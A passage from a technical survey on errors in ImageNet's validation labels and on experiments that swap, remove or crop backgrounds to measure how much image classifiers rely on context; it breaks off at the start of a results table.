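The training labels have similar problems. Beyer and colleagues used the model BiT-L to remove the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels contradicted its predictions, and changed the loss so that a model could give several answers. After long training, a ResNet-50 reached 78.5% accuracy on the original validation labels, compared with 76.0% for the standard method.

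### ReImageNet, the relabelling of 2026

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ReImageNet, the most thorough set of new labels. Seven annotators trained for the project went through all 50,000 validation photographs, working on related classes together, such as all the terriers. Before labelling a class, they looked through its pictures, consulted references and wrote a working definition. Then they drew a box around each object and named it, with suggestions from a detector and from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

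At first the annotators tried to label everything. But some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and using the surroundings. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the researchers changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first glance.

Annotators needed context even for some large objects. Two of the photographs show white cream on someone's skin. In one, the background looks like a festival, which suggests body paint, and in the other, a woman in a bikini is on a beach, which suggests sunscreen. Volkov and colleagues admit that either label could fit either picture. A model that used the background to label these pictures would be doing what the annotators did.

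| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, which is the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 pictures with a wrong label, or about 12%. The two rows with several classes add up to 33.3%.

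ReImageNet has its own weaknesses. All seven annotators have a European background, and none is an expert in the difficult animal classes. The suggested names may have influenced their choice of labels. The annotators are still doing a second round of checking, in which they see suggestions from multimodal language models, but the researchers expect only minor changes.

### Why estimates of multi-label pictures run from 11% to 33%

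The lowest estimate of the share of pictures with several labels is 11.0%, from a search for label errors by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues. It covers only 5,440 pictures that an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabelled, so it is weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole. In ReaL, 14.9% of all validation pictures have several labels, but the researchers kept the original label for half of the validation set without showing those pictures to anyone. Those pictures count as having one label however many objects they contain. Among the pictures that people did examine, about 29% had several labels, including some where two class names mean the same thing.

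Tsipras and colleagues found more than one object in 21.6% of images. Their workers gave each object one name and could choose only from names that models had proposed and other workers had accepted. ReImageNet's annotators could box any object they noticed and were at first told to label everything. They also gave some objects two labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool".

Double labels of this kind explain little of the difference. Only 912 of ReImageNet's 16,666 multi-label pictures lack a second object with its own label, and the share would still be 31.5% without them. Most of the range therefore reflects how many pictures people looked at and how freely they could add names. A third is the best estimate for objects that someone would notice at a glance, and a stricter rule about what counts as noticeable would lower it.

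### How 12% wrong fits with a precision of 99.7%

The builders found 5 errors in 1,500 test photographs. At an error rate of 12%, they would have found about 180, so chance cannot explain the gap. The builders' checkers judged whether the proposed object was in the picture, while ReImageNet's annotators worked out which classes were there. A checker who sees a desert snake with horns may well accept the label "Saharan horned viper". ReImageNet's annotators traced one such photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a very similar American snake.

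Even when workers were asked the lenient question, none of them ticked the ImageNet label for 150 of the 10,000 pictures that Tsipras and colleagues studied. That is 1.5% of the pictures, five times the error rate the builders reported.

The 12% depends on choices too. ReImageNet counts a label as wrong if the object is present but nobody noticed it at first glance, which raises the figure. But the annotators preferred redefining a class to discarding its pictures, which lowers it. For instance, WordNet's definition of "ear" refers to a spike of grain, but most of the pictures show corn.

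Kisel and colleagues, in *Flaws of ImageNet*, describe more classes whose pictures don't match their names. All 50 validation pictures for "canoe" show kayaks. The class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat, also contains wild cats and many tigers. Even careful people will label pictures differently when a class has no clear definition. Kisel and colleagues found that at least two of the earlier relabellings had covered 57% of the validation pictures, but had agreed on the labels for only 33%.

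Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReaL with ReImageNet picture by picture, leaving out those on which an annotator was unsure. For 86% of the pictures, the two agree on whether the original label is right. The label is wrong according to both for 6% of the pictures, and according to at least one for 20%. It is hard to say where in this range the true error rate lies, but even 6% is about twenty times the 0.3% implied by the builders' figure of 99.7% correct. That figure is credible only as an answer to an easier question, whether the picture shows something that could pass for the named object.

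### Wild animals

Wild animals make up 27% of the classes. For *Bugs in the Data*, 20 experts with at least graduate-level education in the relevant field examined 13,450 validation photographs from these 269 classes. They judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the photographs were mislabeled.

The errors follow patterns. Black-footed ferrets are rare and nocturnal, and almost all the pictures with that label show pet ferrets indoors. "Kit fox" is the name of a species, but people also call any young fox a kit, and 92% of the pictures show young foxes of other species. Many of the wrong pictures in "leaf beetle" show other beetles on leaves. In each case the search engine found pictures that matched the words in the label, and the workers did not know enough to reject them.

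A class can also have correct labels but a narrow selection of pictures. In five of the fish classes, including tench and sturgeon, 62% of the pictures show people, often anglers holding up their catch. A model could therefore use a person's hands as a cue for the fish.

Only one to three experts judged each group of animals, and ties counted as correct labels, which makes the 12.3% cautious in that respect. ReImageNet's similar figure of 12% does not confirm it, because ReImageNet covers every class and relies on non-experts. A separate check does support the experts. *Flaws of ImageNet* reports that a specialist relabelled four weasel-family classes and found 68% of the labels correct for mink, 44% for weasel, 32% for polecat and 2% for black-footed ferret. These results also count against Beyer and colleagues' decision to give the original label an extra vote for animals.

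### Which models gain from corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class. Under ReImageNet, a guess counts as correct if it matches any class the annotators found in the picture. The table lists eight of the ten models. Its last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the original error rate, which is the net share of each model's errors that disappeared.

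| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.10 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.09 | 21% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.39 | 18% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.25 | 17% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.20 | 9% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.16 | 9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.70 | 7% |
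| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 | under 1% |

The first three are multimodal language models, general-purpose models that take pictures and text as input and answer in text. SigLIP 2 learned from pictures and their captions, like CLIP. DINOv3 learned from unlabelled pictures, but in this test its predictions came from the labels of the most similar ImageNet training photographs. The last three are supervised classifiers, meaning their training included ImageNet's labels.

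The language models gain the most points, but they also started with the most errors. As a share of errors, their gain is about the same as SigLIP 2's, so the difference between those two groups is mostly due to how much room each had to improve. This does not explain why the models that use ImageNet's labels gain much less, even in proportion to their errors. The language models remain well behind under either set of labels, though their scores also depend on the prompt and on how researchers match free text to the class names.

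One explanation is that supervised classifiers have learned the dataset's labelling habits, including its mistakes. The training pictures came from the same kind of search, so a classifier sees many pet ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" and learns to repeat the mistake. It gets credit for those answers under the original labels and loses it when someone corrects them.

If ReImageNet is right, EVA-02 must repeat ImageNet's wrong labels fairly often. The original label is correct for 43,964 of the 48,114 pictures, or 91.4%. A model that recognised everything, and always guessed which object the label named, would score 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02 scores 91.3%, although it gets about 3% of those 43,964 pictures wrong. To score that high, it must have repeated the wrong label for at least a third of the other 4,150.

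*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for an earlier, partial relabelling that covered 625 classes. They imply that when annotators rejected a picture's ImageNet label but found another class that fit, EVA-02 still gave the rejected label 61% of the time. GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, did so 38% of the time.

Some of those rejected labels may have been right. Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the disputed pictures again, along with GPT-4o's anonymised answers. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, the annotators adopted its answer in whole or in part for about half of the pictures. If the new labels contain many mistakes, a very accurate classifier will seem to repeat errors when it is correct. Seeing GPT-4o's answers could also have biased the labels in favour of language models.

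Older relabellings help with the second worry, because their annotators never saw a language model's answers. For each relabelling, the next table scores models on the pictures where it replaced the original label with a single new one, counting the new label as correct.

| Relabelling | Pictures | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 1,327 | 16.4% | 29.3% |
| ReaL | 3,583 | 30.5% | 37.5% |
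| ReImageNet | 2,763 | 35.6% | 46.1% |

GPT-5.4 is ahead in every row, although EVA-02 beats it by 16 points on single-class pictures whose original label ReImageNet accepts. On two other relabellings, GPT-5.4 led by only one to three points, but EVA-02 still lost its usual advantage. If EVA-02 were ahead only because it recognised objects better, it should have kept its lead. Learned labelling habits most likely explain part of the supervised classifiers' advantage and better recognition the rest, since these classifiers still lead by a wide margin under the corrected labels.

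These habits differ from shortcuts because a classifier that calls every ferret a black-footed ferret is responding to the animal but has learned the wrong name. They have a similar effect on benchmark-task alignment, though, because they raise the score without making the classifier better at naming objects correctly.

Evidence is less clear on whether supervised classifiers tend to predict ImageNet's label instead of the main object. ReImageNet marks the objects that people notice immediately, and in 323 multi-label pictures these all belong to one class. Two vision-language models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4, named that class in 82% and 80% of the pictures, compared with 74% and 63% for the supervised classifiers EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2. However, Qwen3-VL, also a vision-language model, named it in only 68%, which is lower than EVA-02.

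### Wrong labels in harder test sets

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet's pictures or its list of classes, often to find out where models fail. Wrong labels in these sets can make models look worse than they are. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong using two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2. On ImageNet-V2, the replication by Recht and colleagues, the two models gave the same answer for 6,801 pictures, and that answer contradicted the label for 11.2% of them. On ImageNet itself, the models' shared answer contradicted the ReImageNet label only 4.7% of the time. If bad labels account for the difference, 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 labels are wrong.

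The researchers call this a lower bound, and it may be one for a set that resembles ImageNet. But it assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new pictures as on the old ones. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose builders kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The two models could easily agree on a wrong answer more often there, which would make the estimate of at least 5.8% wrong labels too high.

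Selecting pictures that models get wrong creates a problem of its own. A model fails when a picture is hard, but it also fails when the label is wrong, so wrong labels pile up among the failures. Guo expresses this as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of pictures that pass the selection, c is the share of wrongly labelled pictures that pass, and θ is the share of wrong labels among those that pass. When Guo kept only the validation pictures that all 66 of a group of supervised classifiers got wrong, f was about 3.8% and c about 21%. With π at 11.1%, the formula gives 61%, in line with the count of wrong labels according to ReImageNet. Only 11% of the selected pictures were what the builder of a hard test would want: correctly labelled, with a single class that no model named.

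Guo's November 2026 audit covers two published sets. One of them, ImageNet-Hard, contains pictures that CLIP misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops, and about half of these pictures come from ImageNet. Of the 5,464 ImageNet pictures whose labels can be settled using ReImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the answers accepted in ImageNet-Hard. A single annotator, who did not see any model's answers, rejected 41% of the labels for pictures from other sources.

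The same annotator rejected far fewer labels in ImageNet-A, only 10%, which is about the same as the rate for ImageNet. After models had selected the pictures, people picked out clear ones of single objects, which probably removed many errors. The 10% leaves out 60 of the 200 pictures, which the annotator could not decide on. Depending on those, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The annotator also missed 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong in a set of control pictures.

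Guo also had two recent AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong if both models rejected it. This method caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found in ImageNet-A, compared with 65% of those in ImageNet-Hard's other sources. An audit by AI alone would therefore have made ImageNet-A look almost free of errors.

Correcting the labels changes scores on ImageNet-Hard less than these error rates suggest. For the half that comes from ImageNet, adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when Guo accepted only those classes, and left out pictures that had none, the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong, but lost almost as much for naming objects that were not there. The ranking of models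 stayed nearly the same. Low accuracy on ImageNet-Hard so reflects real failures as well as bad labels, though about half of the best model's original errors were on pictures whose accepted answers were all wrong.

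## Experiments that change the background

To find out which parts of a picture a classifier uses to choose its answer, researchers remove the object or the background, or paste the object onto a different background, and see how the classifier's answers change. Relabelling a picture shows only what is in it.

### Objects alone and backgrounds alone

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained one copy of AlexNet on the contents of the boxes that ImageNet provides for many of its objects, and another on photographs with those boxes blacked out. The copy trained on backgrounds named the right class out of 1,000 for 14.4% of test pictures, while random guessing would get 0.1%.

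To compare the networks with people, the researchers merged the classes into 127 broader ones. Volunteers who knew the list then spent about two minutes on each of 256 pictures. When only the object was visible, people scored 81.3% and AlexNet 75.3%. When only the background was visible, people scored 18.4% and AlexNet 41.7%. The background comparison favours the network, which had been trained on 289,031 pictures with the objects blacked out. The black rectangles also reveal the size and proportions of the missing object.

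This experiment shows that backgrounds contain information about the classes, since a network learned to name classes from them. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier uses that information. AlexNet trained on whole photographs got only 3.8% of the blacked-out pictures right, perhaps because it had never seen pictures like them. A better test leaves the object in place and changes the background.

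### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built such a test, ImageNet-9, in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore (other than dogs), insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes because too few photographs in each original class have bounding boxes. Each broad class has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs, all with exactly one bounding box.

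The researchers then made seven altered versions of every photograph. For some versions, they removed everything inside the object's bounding box. For others, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline, and discarded bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
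| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random picture of the next class on the list |

The new backgrounds come from the Only-BG-T pictures, so a pasted dog does not end up beside the bird that was there before.

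The background gap is the difference between two of these versions:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background around the object, and these could lower accuracy whatever the new background shows. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would include this effect. Subtracting Mixed-Rand accuracy from Mixed-Same accuracy largely cancels it out, because both sets of pictures have the same defects.

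The measured effect of the background depends heavily on the choice of control. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell by 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but 13.9 of those points were already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the right class. The background gap is the remaining 6.0 points.

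The gap may slightly understate how much models depend on backgrounds. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a same-class swap can put a seabird in a forest. If that confuses the model, its Mixed-Same score falls, and the gap excludes that loss. A background that makes a model confuse two kinds of bird has no effect on the gap either, since both answers count as "bird".

### The results, model by model

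Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on a larger nine-class set, which also includes the photographs without boxes. The gap was 6 to 14 points for the first five and 13 to 22 points for the other five. The next table shows the results for ResNet-50 with four training sets.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes, large set | Trained on nine classes, small set | Trained on random backgrounds |
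|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 | 20.2 | −0.2 |
| Background only (Only-BG-T) | 17.8% | 43.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |
| Object on black (Only-FG) | not reported | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |

Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly classified about 40% to 50% of the original photographs, while guessing among the nine classes would give 11%. Some of this accuracy could come from the size of the object, which the filled-in box can reveal. To check, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black on background-only pictures, and it got about 23% right. The size of the box therefore helps, but not nearly enough to explain the results.

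It is unclear why training on ImageNet gives a smaller gap. One idea is that telling 1,000 classes apart forces a network to rely on the object. Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on the same pictures divided into 9 to 144 classes, but using 144 classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. They also reported that adding training pictures had little effect, although in their full results the gap falls from 20.2 points with the small nine-class training set to 14.3 with the large one.

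The ImageNet-trained network may score low on background-only images simply because it can predict any of the 1,000 classes, including "cliff" and "pier". When the object is gone, it may correctly label something in the scene that isn't one of the nine classes.

### Two figures that need care

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the classifier predict the background's class instead. They don't name the model behind this figure, but the examples beside it come from a ResNet-50 trained on the large nine-class set. The most misleading insect background made that network classify 52% of the other objects as insects.

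This figure applies when someone can try every available background on an object and keep one that causes a misclassification. With backgrounds chosen at random, the same ResNet-50 was still right 75.6% of the time.

The other figure, that about 35% of images need their background, comes from the network trained on the small nine-class set, the weakest of the ordinary networks in the table. It is the share of images that the network got right in the original and wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. But Mixed-Rand pictures also have pasting defects, and their new backgrounds may mislead the network. The network's accuracy fell by 32 points between the original and Mixed-Rand pictures, and 12 of those points were already lost on Mixed-Same. The share of images that need a background of the right class is therefore probably nearer 20% for this network, and lower for the better ones.

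### Does the background override the object?

A background gap alone doesn't prove that the background does any harm, since both the fill-in example and the override example would produce a gap. The two examples differ in how well a classifier could do from the object alone.

The network trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, where backgrounds were unrelated to the labels, classified 71.5% of the Mixed-Rand test pictures correctly. The ordinary network, trained on the same number of photographs, classified 53.6% correctly. The objects were therefore clear enough for a network to classify at least 71.5% of the test pictures, and the ordinary network's shortfall of about 18 points looks like the override example.

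Part of the shortfall could come from training, since only one of the two networks had trained on pasted pictures. But the ordinary network also scored higher with objects on black (63.2%) than on random backgrounds (53.6%). It had trained on neither, so the wrong background lowered its accuracy more than having no background did. Clutter probably explains some of that difference, because even the network trained on random backgrounds scored about three points lower on them than on black. The ResNet-50 trained on the large set shows the same pattern, with 84.1% on black and 75.6% on random backgrounds.

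### What training on random backgrounds fixes and costs

Training on random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap. On Mixed-Next pictures, where objects of a given class always appear on backgrounds from the same wrong class, the network trained this way scored 71.1%, compared with 48.8% for one trained normally. When shown only backgrounds, the network trained on random backgrounds did barely better than chance.

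Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points, from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this drop probably came from training on pasted pictures rather than from losing useful context. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Same pictures, which have pasting defects but backgrounds of the right class, and it reached only 75.0% on the original photographs. This suggests that training on pasted pictures of any kind accounts for about 11 of the 12.7 points, and making the backgrounds random for only about 2. The estimate is rough, since swapping backgrounds within a class also breaks finer links, such as that between a particular bird and its habitat. Still, better cut-outs might remove much of the drop.

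### Better models use backgrounds more and are misled less

Xiao and colleagues compared five ImageNet-trained networks. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on background-only pictures, so progress on the benchmark included getting better at using backgrounds. But their accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose even faster, and the background gap tended to shrink. From the weakest network to the strongest, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 15.7% to 20.6%, while the gap fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points.

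The two trends are compatible because background-only pictures contain no object evidence to outweigh the background. For example, a weak network might get 3 units of evidence from an object and 2 from its background, while a strong network gets 6 and 3. The strong network does better when only the background is left. But when the object and background suggest different classes, the object's evidence exceeds the background's by 3 units in the strong network and only 1 in the weak one.

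These results mostly support the view that ImageNet scores track object recognition. From the weakest network to the strongest, ImageNet accuracy rose by 12 percentage points and accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose by 21 or 22, so the higher ImageNet scores did not come only from reading backgrounds. But five networks are a small sample, and the ones in between don't follow the trends neatly.

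In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested 13 networks, including newer ones, on all kinds of ImageNet classes. They took objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and placed them on photographs of real scenes and textures or on abstract backgrounds such as white, black and random noise. They also had people rate how well the objects in each class were preserved when cut out. The last column of the table covers only classes with the highest rating.

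| Model | Unaltered | Abstract backgrounds | Real backgrounds | Fall on real backgrounds | Same fall, best cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 51.5% | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 25.4 | 22.4 |

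The four most accurate of the 13 networks lost the least accuracy when the background changed, which supports the trend that Xiao and colleagues found. There are exceptions, such as ViT-L, which is more accurate than ResNet-152 on unaltered pictures but loses more accuracy when the background changes.

These falls are measured from accuracy on the unaltered photographs, without a same-class control, so they include the effect of pasting. The cut-out ratings give some idea of its size. For ConvNeXt-L, the most robust network, accuracy falls by 9.5 points across all classes and by about half that where the cut-outs are best. Piekarek and Szyc's headline figure is 6.4 points, which fits classes with good or very good cut-outs. Poor cut-outs may not explain all of this difference, because networks may also rely less on the background to recognise objects that are easy to cut out.

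All 13 networks did worse on real backgrounds than on abstract ones. With the best cut-outs, ConvNeXt-L lost only 1.6 points on abstract backgrounds, so it hardly needs the original scene to recognise these objects. It lost another 3.3 points when real but unrelated scenes replaced the abstract backgrounds. As in ImageNet-9, a wrong background seems to hurt recognition more than a missing one.

### Classes that collapse and classes that improve

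The average fall is 10 or 20 points, but results differ greatly between classes. The next table gives the average over all 13 networks.

| Class | Unaltered | Real backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Maypole | 98.4% | 10.2% |
| Basketball | 96.4% | 21.9% |
| Pickelhaube | 84.6% | 7.2% |
| Neck brace | 73.7% | 0.4% |
| Loudspeaker | 62.2% | 80.1% |
| Hook | 35.9% | 44.7% |

Relabelling left open whether models choose "pickelhaube" because they recognise the helmet or because they see a soldier in uniform. Without the soldier, they almost never recognised the helmet. This suggests that they rely on the uniform, but people rated the cut-outs for this class as questionable, as they did for maypoles and neck braces. A person might not recognise a neck brace without a neck either, since it is a curved piece of foam. The basketball result is more convincing, because the raters found its cut-outs acceptable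 and an orange ball with black seams is easy to name without a court or players.

Accuracy on loudspeakers and hooks rises when the background is removed. Their photographs probably contain other things from the list of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet accepts only one label, so a model can recognise everything in the picture and still be marked wrong. Without the background, there are fewer competing answers. Averages over all classes mix these gains with the losses in other classes, so they understate how strongly some classes depend on context.

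### Object size and position

ImageNet's objects are usually large and near the centre. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, asked what happens when they are not. They cut out the contents of each object's box, resized them to a small square and pasted the square in the centre or the top right corner. As the background they used either the object's own photograph or a random one, after an inpainting model had filled in the hole where the object had been. The result is called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. These are the accuracies for objects in the centre:

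| Share of the picture covered by the object | ConvNeXt-Base, own background | ConvNeXt-Base, random background | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 23.4% |
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 45.8% | 11.8% |

For ConvNeXt-Base, the drop in accuracy caused by a random background grows from 12 points to 39 as the object shrinks. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy on random backgrounds by only about another 4 to 7 points. These results agree with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on whichever cue takes up more of the picture.

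Small objects are also harder to see, so a good classifier should rely more on context as the object shrinks. But the objects here were not too small to recognise. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on a balanced mixture of sizes, positions and backgrounds, which raised its accuracy on the smallest central objects on random backgrounds from 11.8% to 54.6%. However, the network may have learned to detect the pasted square, which would not help it with ordinary photographs.

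The random backgrounds also still contain secondary objects, as the researchers acknowledge. When a teapot covers 6% of a picture and a sofa in the new background covers a third, "sofa" is a reasonable answer, but it counts as an error. The lowest scores in the table are therefore partly due to allowing only one label per picture.

Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because it can add cues of its own. A model trained on many photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The same concern applies to *ObjectCompose* (Malik, 2024), which uses text-to-image models to generate the new background. Generated scenes avoid the hard edges of a cut-out, but the generator may tend to produce scenes that suit the object.

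Hard-Spurious-ImageNet also shows that a higher ImageNet score can come with lower accuracy on changed backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. The second recipe used heavier data augmentation, which alters and mixes training pictures, and raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. But accuracy fell from 46.6% to 36.4% when the object covered a quarter of the picture and was in the corner of a random background. Accuracy also fell for smaller objects in the corner, but rose for small objects in the centre.

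The network gained four points on ImageNet without getting better at recognising objects in unusual places. CutMix, one ingredient of that recipe, may be partly responsible. It pastes a patch of one training picture into another and divides the label between them by area, so a network learns to assign only a quarter of the label to a patch that covers a quarter of the picture.

Three newer architectures in the study, CoAtNet, Hiera and MViTv2, beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet by three to four points but lost more accuracy than ResNet-50 from random backgrounds when the object was large and central. So although backgrounds tend to mislead networks with higher ImageNet scores less, a trend that holds across many networks, a particular improvement in score doesn't guarantee this.

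### Cropping out the surroundings

Cropping avoids pasting. Volkov and colleagues used the boxes they had drawn for ReImageNet to make 96,051 tight crops, each containing one object. They also made 38,628 expanded crops, each by enlarging a box as far as possible without touching another object's box.

| Model | Whole picture | Largest tight crop | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
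| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 loses 33 points on the full set of tight crops, and Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, loses 16. Volkov and colleagues conclude that removing the scene greatly worsens the performance of supervised classifiers, and that multimodal language models are much more robust.

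Lost context doesn't account for all of the 33 points. On a whole picture, a model gets credit for naming any object that the annotators found. On the crops, it must name every object, including small, distant ones, which are only a few dozen pixels across and turn blurry when enlarged. Supervised classifiers rarely see such blurry crops in training.

The expanded crops help separate these effects because they keep 82% of the picture on average, including most of the surroundings. All eight models tested still lost 10 to 14 points, so much of that loss must come from having to name one particular object. For the largest object in each picture, the closest match to the usual ImageNet task, the supervised models lost 9 to 11 points with tight cropping, and Gemma 4 lost about 6.

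Even these smaller losses are partly due to unfamiliar framing. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, AlexNet trained on whole photographs lost 7.5 points when tested on crops. A copy trained on crops, with fewer than half as many pictures, scored 60.8% on crops, while the original scored 58.2% on whole photographs. Removing the context did no harm when the network had been trained without it, although cropping also showed where the object was.

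Gemma 4 is the only multimodal language model in the crop test, so the results can only suggest how the kinds of model differ. It loses less accuracy than EVA-02, even in proportion to its starting accuracy, and slightly overtakes it on the full set of crops. On the largest object, EVA-02 is still 11 points ahead.

### Cues that persist inside the network

All these experiments edit the picture before the classifier sees it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, intervene partway through the computation. A classifier processes a picture in layers, and in the early layers each part of the network's internal state corresponds to a place in the picture. Wang and Lu run the classifier on a picture and on a copy without a certain cue, such as the background. At a chosen layer, they replace the states at the cue's location with those from the copy, and then let the classifier finish. They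 measure

W = (z − z′) / (z − z₀)

where z is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, z₀ is its score for the copy without the cue, and z′ is its score after the replacement. If W is 1, the replacement at that layer works as well as removing the cue from the picture. If W is 0, it has no effect.

The main experiments use two datasets built to contain shortcuts: Waterbirds, which has birds pasted onto land or water, and UrbanCars, which has cars shown with scenes and objects that hint at the type of car. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers, typically starting around 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the background had spread to other locations, including the object's.

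In the paper subtitled "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", the cues are removed inside the network, not from the picture. Editing the background out of a picture does remove its influence, because the classifier never receives it. The paper's result is not very surprising, since deep networks combine information from the whole picture by design, but it means that masking the background's location in the last layers will not make a classifier ignore the background.

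Wang and Lu therefore trained a small additional network to choose an earlier layer and reconstruct its states as they would be without the cue. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, while average accuracy fell by only half a point. Removing the cue from the picture raised worst-case accuracy to only 85.7% and lowered the average by 2.7 points. To use the method, someone must specify the cue and its location, which is easy in these datasets but much harder across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

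### The case for using context

People use context too. Volunteers who saw only backgrounds were right 18% of the time with 127 classes to choose from, far above chance, and ReImageNet's annotators relied on the scene to tell sunscreen from body paint. Xiao and colleagues grant that a background can be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. But they argue that most ImageNet photographs show a recognisable object, and that models still seem to depend on the background more than people do. They did not test people on the mixed pictures, so the size of that difference is unknown.

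Random backgrounds are also rare outside the laboratory. If one ordinary picture in ten had a background unrelated to its object, a gap of 14 points would lower a classifier's overall accuracy by 1.4 points, and a gap of 6 points would lower it by 0.6. The loss could be much larger for users whose pictures are systematically unusual or whose objects are small.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue that the usual remedy, training models to ignore backgrounds, discards useful evidence. In one of their examples, the surroundings help to identify a bear whose distinctive facial markings are partly hidden. They propose classifying the object and the whole picture separately, then using the answer with the higher confidence.

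A detector first proposes boxes that seem to contain objects, without naming them, and gives each a score w for how object-like it is. The classifier then labels each crop with a confidence p. The method picks the crop with the highest product wp, and uses its label if

w · p > w₁ · p_F

where w₁ is the highest object score in the picture and p_F is the classifier's confidence on the whole picture. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture. The table compares the three approaches for ConvNeXt, a supervised classifier, and SigLIP 2, which learned from captions. ObjectNet contains objects photographed in unusual settings and poses, and Hard ImageNet contains classes with strongly predictive backgrounds.

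| Test set | ConvNeXt: whole picture | Crop | Combined | SigLIP 2: whole picture | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
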